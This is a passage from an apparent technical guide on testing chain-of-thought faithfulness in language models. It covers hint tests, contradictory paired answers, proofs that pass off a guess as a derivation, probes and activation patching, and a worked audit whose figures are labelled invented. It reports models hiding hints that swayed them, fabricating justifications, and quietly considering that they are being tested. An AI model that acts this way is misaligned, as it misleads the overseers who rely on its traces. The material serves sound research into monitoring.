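One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered no again. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts. A preference for "no" would explain both answers, but it appears in neither argument.

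The researchers tested 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or towards no across the whole group of similar questions.
- The question it did worse on was the one where this lean pointed to the wrong answer.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 0.04%, or only two pairs, with a small budget for extended thinking, and slightly higher with a much larger budget. With the small budget, Claude had often declined to answer for lack of information, while with the larger one it sometimes made up reasons for a yes or a no.

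These percentages cannot be compared with those from hint tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out the hint in three-quarters of the cases where a hint had changed its answer, whereas the 0.04% is a share of all pairs, including the great majority where no bias decided the answer. The low rate therefore shows that such contradictions were rare, but it does not show whether Claude would have reported a bias when it had one.

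The lowest rates are also too small to interpret with confidence. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their questions are still ambiguous after filtering, which is higher than the rate for R1 or Claude. For models with higher rates, another possible explanation is that the wording affects which facts the model recalls. That can't explain every case, because in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts both times but changed its argument.

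In a version for Knights and Knaves, a researcher would ask the model "Is Zoey a knight?" and "Is Zoey a knave?" in separate conversations. If the model answered yes to both, differences in recall could not explain it, because the puzzle provides all the facts.

### Unjustified leaps in hard mathematics

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for traces that present a guess as a proof. They used 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics contest, and kept only responses with correct answers. A language model then picked out the steps the written argument depended on and answered eight questions about each, including whether the step was illogical and whether the trace acknowledged this. The researchers read every response the model flagged.

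In one problem, the task is to find every positive integer n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that a careful examination of the constraints ruled out every n from 2 upwards, although the trace contained no such examination. Its final answer, n = 1, was correct.

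Reasoning models took fewer of these shortcuts than ordinary models from the same three developers. Leaked problems don't seem to fully explain the shortcuts, since some also appeared on the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended.

A step checker would catch this fault, so it is primarily a failure of validity. One could also call it unfaithful, because something other than the written argument must have led to the right answer, and because the stronger models recognised the same step as illogical in a separate conversation. That recognition is weaker evidence than it seems. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's models also recognised illogical steps from their own proofs, which may show only that they failed to apply a rule they knew.

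### When leaving out a hint matters

Omitting a hint is different from misreporting a deduction that the answer needed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that complete faithfulness is a very high bar and that most safety analyses may not need it. It suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad for tasks that take many steps or a lot of planning, rather than as a full account of the model's reasoning. A model can adopt a professor's answer without a scratchpad, so the hint can affect the answer without appearing in the trace. A long deduction is harder to leave out if the model needs to write down the intermediate results.

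Anthropic's team accepts part of this: their questions were not hard enough to require a trace, and they think a model might be unable to avoid revealing its reasoning on harder tasks. The results of Yu and colleagues, described in the previous section, fit this view, since traces mattered most on tasks that models could not learn to solve without them. But those results concern how much models depend on their traces, and a model that needs its trace for the deduction could still omit the hint it used to decide where to look.

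Macar and colleagues describe several ways an unmentioned hint might affect a model's reasoning. It might cause an obviously illogical step, affect only how the model frames the question, or slightly bias many sentences. In the last case, every sentence could be true, and a reader would see nothing wrong. Resampling the trace from different points can help tell these possibilities apart.

On logic puzzles, how much an omission matters depends on whether the hint is right. No valid derivation can lead to a wrong answer, so a model that follows a wrong hint must either write an invalid step or give an answer that its steps don't support. A step checker will find the problem even if the trace never mentions the hint. If the hint is right, every step can be valid and the checker will find nothing. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants to know whether the model can write a sound derivation,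 but finding out whether it could have solved the puzzle unaided requires testing it without the hint.

### Reasoning text in the models of late 2026

Hint tests need a reader who can understand the trace, and traces are becoming harder to understand. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same underlying model, describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Dense text can still be faithful, but a judge is more likely to miss a brief mention of a hint in it. The same document reports that the model fairly often takes into account that someone may be testing or grading it, and does not always put this in words. Hint tests are designed to detect this kind of omission, which here occurred without a planted hint.

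OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, raises a different problem. Fortune (2026), following a report by The Information, wrote that part of the model uses "recurrent depth". This design, also called a looped transformer, sends information through some layers more than once before producing a token, so ten layers used three times allow up to thirty operations in sequence. The model can then do more work between written tokens. The Information reported that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra does not perform substantially more operations in sequence between tokens than GPT-4 did.

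The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that looping does not by itself remove the written reasoning. A looped model may need fewer written steps, but a larger ordinary model may too. The amount of computation between tokens therefore matters more than whether it comes from loops or extra layers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra solved much harder mathematics problems without written reasoning than its predecessor did. In these tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which expresses difficulty as a length of time, Astra reached 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3.6 minutes. Leaked problems may have inflated the result, and it does not show how much of the gain came from looping. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) gives better pretraining as one reason that models have become much more capable without written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview*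 (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, though the company has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text.

This limits METR's argument, because a model like Astra may be able to solve a puzzle without a scratchpad even if a 7-billion-parameter model has to write out its deductions. A tester should therefore measure each model's accuracy without a trace before treating its trace as a record of reasoning the model needed.

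Pachocki also explains why OpenAI tries not to grade the reasoning. If the reward depends only on the outcome, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in its trace. Rewarding traces that pass a step checker would make the traces more valid, but could teach the model to write whatever the checker accepts, regardless of how it found the answer. Rewarding a formal derivation in the answer, as suggested earlier for logic puzzles, avoids some of this pressure because the trace can stay ungraded.

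## Reading the computation inside the model

The tests so far work only with text. They change the prompt, check the trace, or edit the trace to see whether the answer changes. With an open-weight model, researchers can also record and change the numbers the network computes on the way to each token. This can show whether the answer was already fixed before the model wrote the steps, and which parts of the network produced it. The results are easy to overinterpret, though, because a network holds far more information than it uses.

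### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

At every position in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact from them. For the puzzle about Zoey and Oliver, a simple probe would compute

P(Zoey is a knave) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer and position, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training on labelled puzzles sets w and b. Chulin Xie and colleagues used probes like this on their Knights and Knaves models. They gave the model a puzzle followed by a true or false conclusion about one character, and trained a separate probe at each layer to tell the two apart. Researchers usually keep probes simple, because a powerful one could work out the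 fact for itself instead of reading a conclusion that the model had reached.

Papers often report probe results as an AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

A probe can find only what the researcher thought to ask about. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into components, called features, without any labels:

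f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping most entries of f at zero, so each activation becomes a sum of a few features from a large collection. Researchers then look at which inputs activate a feature. For example, one feature might be active wherever the text describes an empty square on a board.

Neither method shows that the information affects the output. A probe could probably read the number of letters in Zoey's name, which has no bearing on who is a knave. To find out what matters, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes:

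- Ablation removes a component of the network, or one direction in its activations.
- Steering adds a direction, such as the average difference between puzzles where Zoey is a knight and puzzles where Zoey is a knave.
- Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. The experimenter might run the model on the original puzzle but insert, at one layer, the activations from the version with one changed word and the opposite answer. If the model now gives that opposite answer, the copied activations were enough to carry it.

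Any large change can disrupt a network, so these experiments need controls too, such as patching in activations from an unrelated puzzle.

### Answers the model holds before it writes them

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (ICML, 2026) studied how early one can tell which answer a reasoning model will give. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on four-option multiple-choice questions. At each point in the trace, they compared predictions from a probe, forced answering and a reader. The reader was another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the text so far and could reply that the trace had not settled on an answer.

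Probes on a single token did no better than chance. The probes that worked used a learned weighted average over all the tokens so far.

On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, while the reader could not identify the answer until later. On the harder science questions in GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The researchers measured this by calculating how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace and taking the difference. A difference of zero means that the model's internal answer and its written one became clear at the same rate.

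| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answering compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is much sharper for R1 than for GPT-OSS. The numbers also compare rates of change, so a reader that stayed 20 points behind the probe throughout would score zero. R1's 0.012 therefore doesn't mean that it needed every step on the hard questions. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe was 80% confident saved half the tokens on GPQA-Diamond and kept 97% of the accuracy.

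The probe may be answering the questions itself, since it draws on the activations of a very large model. The forced-answering results make this less likely, because there the model itself gives the answer. But forced answering can also miss an answer that is already present. In smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, the probe became more accurate as the trace went on, while forced answering did not. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the interruption puts these models in an unfamiliar situation. So if a small puzzle model fails when forced to answer early, it may still have found the solution.

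Two of R1's responses show how the kinds of question differ. When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe was over 90% confident before the trace began, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code, the probe's confidence rose to 90% for the answer that would be right in Python 2, then switched to the correct answer when the trace noted the difference between the versions. High confidence on a probe can therefore precede a change of answer, and in the Python example the written reasoning coincided with the correction.

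The researchers also tested whether backtracking and "aha" moments reflected real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation in 2.0% of the steps in those responses and in 4.5% of the steps in the rest. This supports a link with real uncertainty, but a much weaker one than in the paper's summary, where such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence. Harder questions could also cause both the uncertainty and the backtracking. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe, but this pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, reconsiderations tended to come before the shift.

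### The sentence at which the answer settles

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence at which a model commits to its final answer. They made the model answer after every sentence of a reasoning trace and recorded its confidence pᵢ after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. If confidence is 0.25 before the trace and 0.25, 0.30, 0.92 and 0.95 after its four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence.

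Confidence usually jumped like this. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to MATH-500 problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The timing of the jump depended mostly on the model. Gemma-4-26B often settled after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. After that, the forced answer hardly changed, although the models kept writing phrases such as "wait" and rechecking their work. The researchers call this later part of the trace epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

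One test of this changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for the 2025 AIME. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when 20% of the numbers before the boundary were altered, compared with 95% when the numbers after it were altered. The comparison is uneven because the model saw only the damaged opening in the first condition but still had the whole intact opening in the second.

The word "epiphenomenal" may also be too strong. When a check finds a mistake, the answer changes and the boundary moves to a later sentence, so the only checks left after the boundary are those that found no mistake. Steps after the boundary will therefore look useless even if the habit of checking is valuable. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that these steps have no function. They also left out every problem that the model could solve without a trace, so their results concern traces that did help.

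One of their four test sets, ZebraLogic, consists of logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to match people to attributes. Models often reached a confident wrong answer partway through these puzzles. The median length of gpt-oss-20b's traces was 1,126 tokens when they contained one such answer and 7,034 when they contained four. Stopping early also worked worst on ZebraLogic. The researchers had trained probes on mathematics traces to recognise when the answer had settled. Using these probes to cut gpt-oss-20b's ZebraLogic traces short saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. Apparently, a confident intermediate answer on a logic puzzle is not a reliable sign that the model has finished solving it.

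### Step-by-step agreement on logic tasks

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal and written answers at every step in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It used the logit lens rather than a trained probe. The logit lens applies the model's final output stage to an earlier layer to show which token is already most probable there. The study counted the model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 0.3, and the trace as having reached the answer once the text contained it. These two measures agreed on an average of 61.9% of steps.

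The type of task mattered more than the model. Two of the seven test sets, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, involve following stated relations. PrOntoQA has a fairly explicit chain of deductions, while ProsQA requires the model to plan a path through a network of relations.

| Model | Agreement on PrOntoQA | Agreement on ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.4% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.8% | 4.4% |
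| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52.9% | 32.9% |

In all nine models, the trace and internal answer agreed less on ProsQA. The distilled R1 model solved 98.3% of its ProsQA problems even though its trace and internal answer usually did not match.

In 58% of the mismatches that the team's detectors flagged, the model's internal answer had stabilised before it finished writing. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy essentially unchanged. Cutting the trace at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random step, but some of that advantage arises because a random cut sometimes comes before the model has found the answer.

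The agreement score has weaknesses that matter for logic problems. A trace that mentions the right answer only as a possibility counts as having reached it. An undecided model may also pass the 0.3 threshold when there are only two possible answers, although thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 gave similar overall results. Removing the answer's direction from a late layer changed whether the distilled R1 model was right on up to 55% of ProsQA problems, the largest effect across several intervention strengths. This is some evidence that the internal signal matters.

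Li and colleagues also found that agreement tended to be lower where traces improved accuracy more (correlation −0.42), largely because of ProsQA. This seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' result that traces track the internal answer better on harder questions. Both results can hold if a model needs its opening steps to find a path and then keeps writing after finding one.

### Reinforcement learning on Tic-Tac-Toe

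All these studies examined models that someone else had already trained. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, tracked the activations of small models during reinforcement learning. They chose Tic-Tac-Toe because it has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a program can work out the best move in each. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The reward gave equal weight to making a legal move, using the right format and choosing the best move.

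The table shows how often each model chose a best move. The researchers forced the untrained models to use the same answer format to make the comparison fair.

| Model | Untrained | Trained | Trained, board drawn in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.0% | 75.6% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.4% | 42.1% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.0% | 27.3% | 22.6% |

Learning the format therefore can't explain the gains. But the best model's performance depended heavily on how the prompt presented the board. In the paper's main comparison, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 73% when the prompt described the board in words and 44% when it drew the board with text characters. The table's figures are slightly higher because it uses the best saved copy for each condition. Replacing X and O with random characters lowered the score less.

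Rotating or reflecting a board doesn't change the game, so a model that had learned this symmetry would make the corresponding move on both versions, even when the move was a mistake. Qwen2.5-1.5B did so on 56.7% of pairs of boards from symmetry groups it had trained on and 57.7% of pairs from groups it had never seen. It had not simply memorized the training boards, though, since it chose a best move on 72.9% of positions in the trained groups and 71.9% in the unseen ones.

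Nagar and Tan then examined the activations. They trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary text, so the features would not be tailored to the game, and used them to make a two-dimensional map of all the positions. An F-statistic measures how well a property separates the positions along the map's main axis, relative to the spread within each group. As a check, they trained probes directly on the activations.

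| Property of the position | F before training | F after | Probe AUC before | Probe AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Early, middle or late in the game | 274 | 2,330 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 82 | 194 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Symmetry group | 26 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

(The map is from a middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. For symmetry, the last two columns test whether related boards have more similar activations than unrelated ones.)

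Turn and game stage dominated the map's organisation, while strategy and symmetry had little effect on it. Training changed which of these properties were most prominent, but the probes showed that it made none of them easier to read. Turn became less prominent in the middle layers but was prominent again near the output.

### Does the model use what the probes can read?

Nagar and Tan conclude from this that the gains came from heavier use of information already explicit in the prompt, not from new strategic concepts. Their interventions cast doubt on the first half of that conclusion. Whose turn it was could be read perfectly from the middle layers, but steering those layers along the direction for it never made the model switch to the other player's moves. Turn and game stage alone also can't determine the best square, because many positions share both but need different moves.

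Patching gave a clearer result. The researchers made 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves. Without patching, the model chose the other board's best move in 10 cases. When they copied that board's activations into layer 25 of 28, the model chose it in 66. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Activations from an unrelated board led the model to choose that board's move in only 12 cases. By layer 25, the position where the model gives its answer holds the information that decides the move. This does not show how the model worked out the move, because the earlier computation may happen at other positions in the text.

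The model also didn't use information about whether a position could occur in a real game. At every layer, probes perfectly separated impossible positions from legal ones, but the model played on as usual. The researchers treat this only as an illustration, because the model hadn't been trained to flag impossible positions and the probes could partly rely on the number of pieces.

### Whether choosing one move tests multi-step reasoning

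Tic-Tac-Toe is small enough for a model to manage with much less than a full search, although in principle the best move depends on every possible continuation of the game. The training set contained about 80% of all positions, and many moves require only noticing two pieces in a row.

Guessing also works better than one might expect. With at most two legal moves left, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 83.1% of the time, but a random legal move would have been right 76.0% of the time. With five or more, it was right 63.6% of the time, against 39.2% for random moves. The share of the possible improvement over chance is

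(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

which gives about 30% for the nearly full boards and 40% for the emptier ones. The model was therefore not just good at easy endings, as its raw accuracy suggests.

Nagar and Tan also had models play complete games. The trained Qwen2.5-1.5B never forfeited in 154 games, while the untrained one forfeited 121 of 160. The trained model made optimal moves 77% of the time in the games it completed. This shows that the skill carries over to complete games, but the model still chooses each move separately from a visible board, so it doesn't have to remember a plan.

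A more serious limit is that the researchers read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. As they acknowledge, they did not measure any reasoning that took place during the trace. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Removing three attention heads (components that carry information between positions) from Gemma-4-26B, a vision-language model, reduced the accuracy of its direct answers on a relation-matching task to chance. With the same heads removed, the model scored 100% when it wrote out its reasoning. Studying only the direct answers would have wrongly suggested that those heads were essential to the task.

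The Tic-Tac-Toe traces were unreliable. In one, the model wrote that it could win on a diagonal when that win was not available. In another, its plan relied on forcing the opponent to block at an occupied square. It chose the best move both times. The study is good evidence that a small model can gain a lot of accuracy without learning symmetry or representing strategy more clearly. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model reasons in steps while it writes. A better test would use puzzles with a known chain of deductions, such as Knights and Knaves, and read the activations at the point where each deduction is needed.

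### Quantities represented before they appear in the text

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, did something close to this with the iGSM word problems, whose dependencies are known. They trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch, tested it on solution patterns that were not in the training set, and used probes to check what the model represented at different points.

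Before it wrote the first word of a solution, the model represented which quantities the solution would need. It also represented dependencies between quantities before the question appeared, including dependencies that turned out to be irrelevant. The training solutions did not require this. Probes could also predict some of the model's mistakes before it began to write. These predictions link the internal information to behaviour more closely than an accurate probe alone would, but the link is still a correlation.

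The results help interpret the newer finding that these models sometimes compute towards the usual endpoint instead of the one in the question. A model can represent what a problem needs and still be influenced by habit. Ye and colleagues also found that depth mattered even when the model wrote out its steps. A network with 16 narrow layers solved harder problems than one twice its size with 4 wide layers. They attribute this to the several internal steps the model needs to choose its next computation before writing it in the trace.

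### Circuits for deduction

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a task. *A Implies B* (2024) traces one in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B for a short problem in propositional logic. In one example, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and the facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true. The question is whether C is true. After a few worked examples, the models answer with a short proof that should begin with "A is true".

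To choose even that first letter, the model has to find the right rule and then the fact that satisfies it. The researchers changed the question from C to E, which makes D the right first letter, and patched activations from one version into the other. A small number of attention heads accounted for most of the effect. They fell into four groups with different jobs:

| Job | What a typical head in Gemma-2-9B attended to |
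|---|---|
| Find the rule in question | The conclusion of that rule, with over 85% of its attention |
| Move this information to where the answer begins | The variable in the question, with about 50% |
| Process the facts | The sentence with the relevant fact, with about 60% |
| Decide | The correct first letter, with about 80% |

The researchers tested these roles separately, for example by swapping the order of the rules to see whether the first group followed. They also tested whether the circuit was sufficient by replacing all activations outside it with those from an altered prompt and checking that the answer was mostly preserved. These tests provide much stronger evidence than a probe can, because they show that the model uses the information and roughly in what order.

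The circuit mostly became active only after the question appeared, whereas Ye and colleagues' model computed dependencies in advance. The difference may come from training, since Ye and colleagues' model was trained only on such problems. Three-layer models that the researchers trained only on the logic task solved it almost perfectly, but without such clearly separate stages. Finding separate stages therefore helps explain how a model works, but a model can solve the problem without them.

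*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) covers longer chains. According to the survey by Pan and colleagues, a small transformer learned to find paths through a tree by working backwards from the goal, one level per layer. It stored partial paths at spare positions in the text and looked one step ahead when the chain was too long for its layers. The survey also describes a study of two-step factual questions by Biran and colleagues, in which many failures occurred because the model identified the intermediate fact too late for the remaining layers to use it. Copying the late activations back into an earlier layer corrected some of these errors.

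Those models reasoned without writing, but researchers have also found components that use written steps. Cabannes and colleagues, cited by Pan and colleagues, identified "iteration heads" that read the model's last written result to produce the next one. In a counting task, such a head reads "Step 4" to produce "Step 5". One would expect this kind of mechanism if the written steps were causally important.

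None of this shows that a model trained by reinforcement learning on Knights and Knaves has a similar circuit. *A Implies B* covers a single token that depends on one rule, and even there the models wrote the right proof only 70% to 86% of the time. An assumption that leads to a contradiction several sentences later would be far harder to trace.

### A detector for unfaithful traces

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work for each task, so a general detector would be more practical. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built one called VERITAS in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. It uses a method related to the logit lens to estimate which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce later. They compared faithful and unfaithful traces for the same questions and selected the words that best distinguished them at each layer and stage of the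 trace. A simple classifier then judges whether a trace is faithful from which of these words are active, where they are active, and how the pattern changes over the trace.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful traces, so guessing scores 0.5. BonaFide tests whether traces disclose that the model followed a hint, and LogiQA consists of logic questions.

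| Method, in the tests with Qwen3-4B | BonaFide | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model as judge | 0.581 | 0.606 |
| Probe on the last token of the trace | 0.819 | 0.561 |
| Tracking the answer's probability | 0.631 | 0.709 |
| VERITAS | 0.852 | 0.719 |

Across five datasets, VERITAS averaged 0.749 with Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best alternatives. On the logic questions with Qwen3-4B, it was only one point better than tracking the answer's probability.

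The meaning of these scores depends on how the traces were labelled. BonaFide uses traces in which the model followed a hint to a wrong answer, and it labels the 87.5% that did not acknowledge the hint as unfaithful. Someone who knows the hint can therefore work out the label by reading the trace carefully. The judges were separate models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their weak scores are little evidence of how well a strong reader would do. Expert annotators labelled the other four datasets, including LogiQA. They agreed well with each other, but their labels are judgements about the reasoning, not measurements of the computation behind it. Some of the traces they labelled came from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose activations are not public.

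The activations also mostly came from the wrong model. Wang and colleagues fed finished traces from a range of models through Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B and recorded how these two processed the text, so VERITAS mostly measures how one model represents another model's writing. It may be detecting signs of poor reasoning in the text, which would be useful but would not show what the original model did. To test whether the detector can show that, researchers would have to record a model's activations while it writes its own trace, with an answer key planted in some prompts, and see whether the detector can identify the traces in which the key changed the answer.

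## Combining the tests into a verdict

Probes and patching take more work than any other test and require the model's weights. A claim that a model reasons can fail on an easier test, for example because the untrained model does nearly as well with a better prompt, so it makes sense to start with the easier tests and continue only as far as the claim requires.

### The order of work and the access each test needs

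| Test, from cheap to costly | Access needed | If the provider hides or summarises the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on the score | Answers from the trained and untrained models | Fresh puzzles still work, but outsiders rarely have the untrained model |
| Changed puzzles | Answers | Works in full |
| pass@k | Many answers per puzzle, plus traces to exclude lucky guesses | Works, but lucky guesses count |
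| Step checking | Traces | Works only on a derivation in the visible answer |
| Dependence tests | A way to cut or edit the trace and let the model continue; token probabilities for some measures | Impossible, apart from comparing more and less reasoning |
| Internal measurements | Weights | Impossible |

The order has two exceptions. The random-reward run takes a lot of compute, so it can wait until the less demanding controls are done and some of the gain is still unexplained. Pass@k on Knights and Knaves needs the step checker to rule out lucky guesses.

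Dependence tests require different levels of access to the model. The truncation score from Yu and colleagues uses the probability of the model's final answer at each cut. If a server returns only text, the tester can instead sample several answers at each cut and count how often the final answer appears. The sufficiency score from Yu and colleagues needs only the trace, since it compares two written answers from a second model.

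A tester can run every test in the table on an open-weight model. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS writes its reasoning as ordinary text before its answer (illustrated in the blog post *what is reasoning*, 2026), so the tester can read, cut and edit it.

Closed models allow much less testing. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking* (as of November 2026), no setting returns the raw trace. A different model writes a summary, and recent models omit the summary unless the developer requests it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, which covers GPT-5.5, describes a similar arrangement with optional summaries. Running a step checker on a summary would test the summarising model's writing, which could omit or repair a bad step. Token probabilities may also be unavailable. Microsoft listed them as unsupported for the OpenAI reasoning models it hosted in 2025.

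A tester can still compare accuracy with and without reasoning on some models, if the prompt asks for only the answer. GPT-5.5 has a no-reasoning setting, and Claude Haiku 5.5 can run with thinking off at all but the two highest effort levels. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 do not allow thinking to be turned off. OpenAI also reports how many reasoning tokens each response used, so a tester can check whether the model uses more on larger puzzles. Capping the output cannot replace forced answering, because a model that reaches the cap may return no answer.

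The best remaining option for a closed model is to request a short formal derivation as part of the answer and check the derivation. The prompt should ask for a proof, not a transcript of the model's thinking, because Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse requests for their internal reasoning.

### An invented audit

Suppose a developer has trained a small open model on Knights and Knaves puzzles with three to seven people and wants to know whether it reasons. All numbers in this example are invented. The main test set has 400 new puzzles, 80 for each number of people, and none shares a truth table with a training puzzle.

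| Test (all results invented) | Result |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, best prompt and forced format | 12% |
| Random-reward training, average of four runs | 18% |
| Trained model, fresh puzzles | 348 of 400 (87%) |
| The same puzzles with new role names and reordered statements | 328 of 400 (82%) |
| Eight-person puzzles | 110 of 200 (55%), with 18 unfinished |
| Valid traces among the correct answers to fresh puzzles | 296 of 348 (85%) |
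| Seven-person puzzles solved with a valid trace at least once in 64 attempts | Untrained: 22 of 80 (28%); trained: 71 of 80 (89%) |

Better prompting and random rewards explain little of the gain. The untrained model could already write a sound solution to some seven-person puzzles, so training had something to build on, but the trained model could do so for many more puzzles within 64 attempts.

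The 85% also combines puzzle sizes with different results. All 80 three-person answers are correct and have valid traces. On seven-person puzzles, the model gets 56 of 80 right, and only 39 of those 56 have valid traces. The developer should read some of the 52 correct answers whose traces failed the check, and some whose traces passed, in case the checker misread them.

The next table shows accuracy when the developer cuts the trace and forces an answer.

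| Share of trace kept (all results invented) | Three people | Seven people | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 1% | 20% |
| A quarter | 76% | 4% | 32% |
| Half | 94% | 18% | 54% |
| Three quarters | 99% | 44% | 73% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 87% |

The model can answer most three-person puzzles without writing out any reasoning, but almost no seven-person ones. To check this without interrupting the model, the developer also trains a copy to answer directly. The copy solves 98% of the three-person puzzles and 8% of the seven-person ones, which supports this conclusion.

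A fair verdict is that the model usually solves new puzzles of the trained sizes and usually derives the answer soundly. On the largest of these puzzles, it needs its written steps, but 30% of its correct answers have faulty derivations. The audit gives no evidence about other kinds of puzzle, and without a hint test it can't establish whether the traces are faithful.

### How many puzzles the audit needs

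The 87% is an estimate from 400 puzzles. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the accuracy on all puzzles of this kind, from a method whose ranges contain the true value about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured share, n is the number of puzzles and z is 1.96. With p = 0.87 and n = 400, the interval runs from 83.3% to 89.9%.

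The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same range here, but it is unreliable for small sets and extreme scores. For the 80 correct answers out of 80 on three-person puzzles, it gives a range from 100% to 100%, which would rule out any errors, while the Wilson interval gives 95.4% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that in simulations with 100 questions, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

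To judge the 5-point drop after rewording, the developer should compare each puzzle with its own reworded version. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of pairing for comparing two models, because some questions are hard for both and the shared difficulty cancels out. The same reasoning applies to one model on two versions of a puzzle. Suppose the model solved 40 puzzles only in the original wording and 20 only in the new one. The variance of the paired difference is then

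v = 60/400 − (20/400)² = 0.1475

and the 95% interval for the drop is 5 ± 1.96 √(0.1475/400), or 1.2 to 8.8 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give a range from about 0 to 10 points, which leaves it unclear whether rewording matters at all.

The number of puzzle pairs needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop d, with a 5% false-alarm rate, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² v / d² ≈ 7.85 × 0.1475 / 0.05² ≈ 463

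With 400 pairs, the audit had only about a 74% chance of detecting a true 5-point drop. Without pairing, it would have needed about 820 puzzles in each wording.

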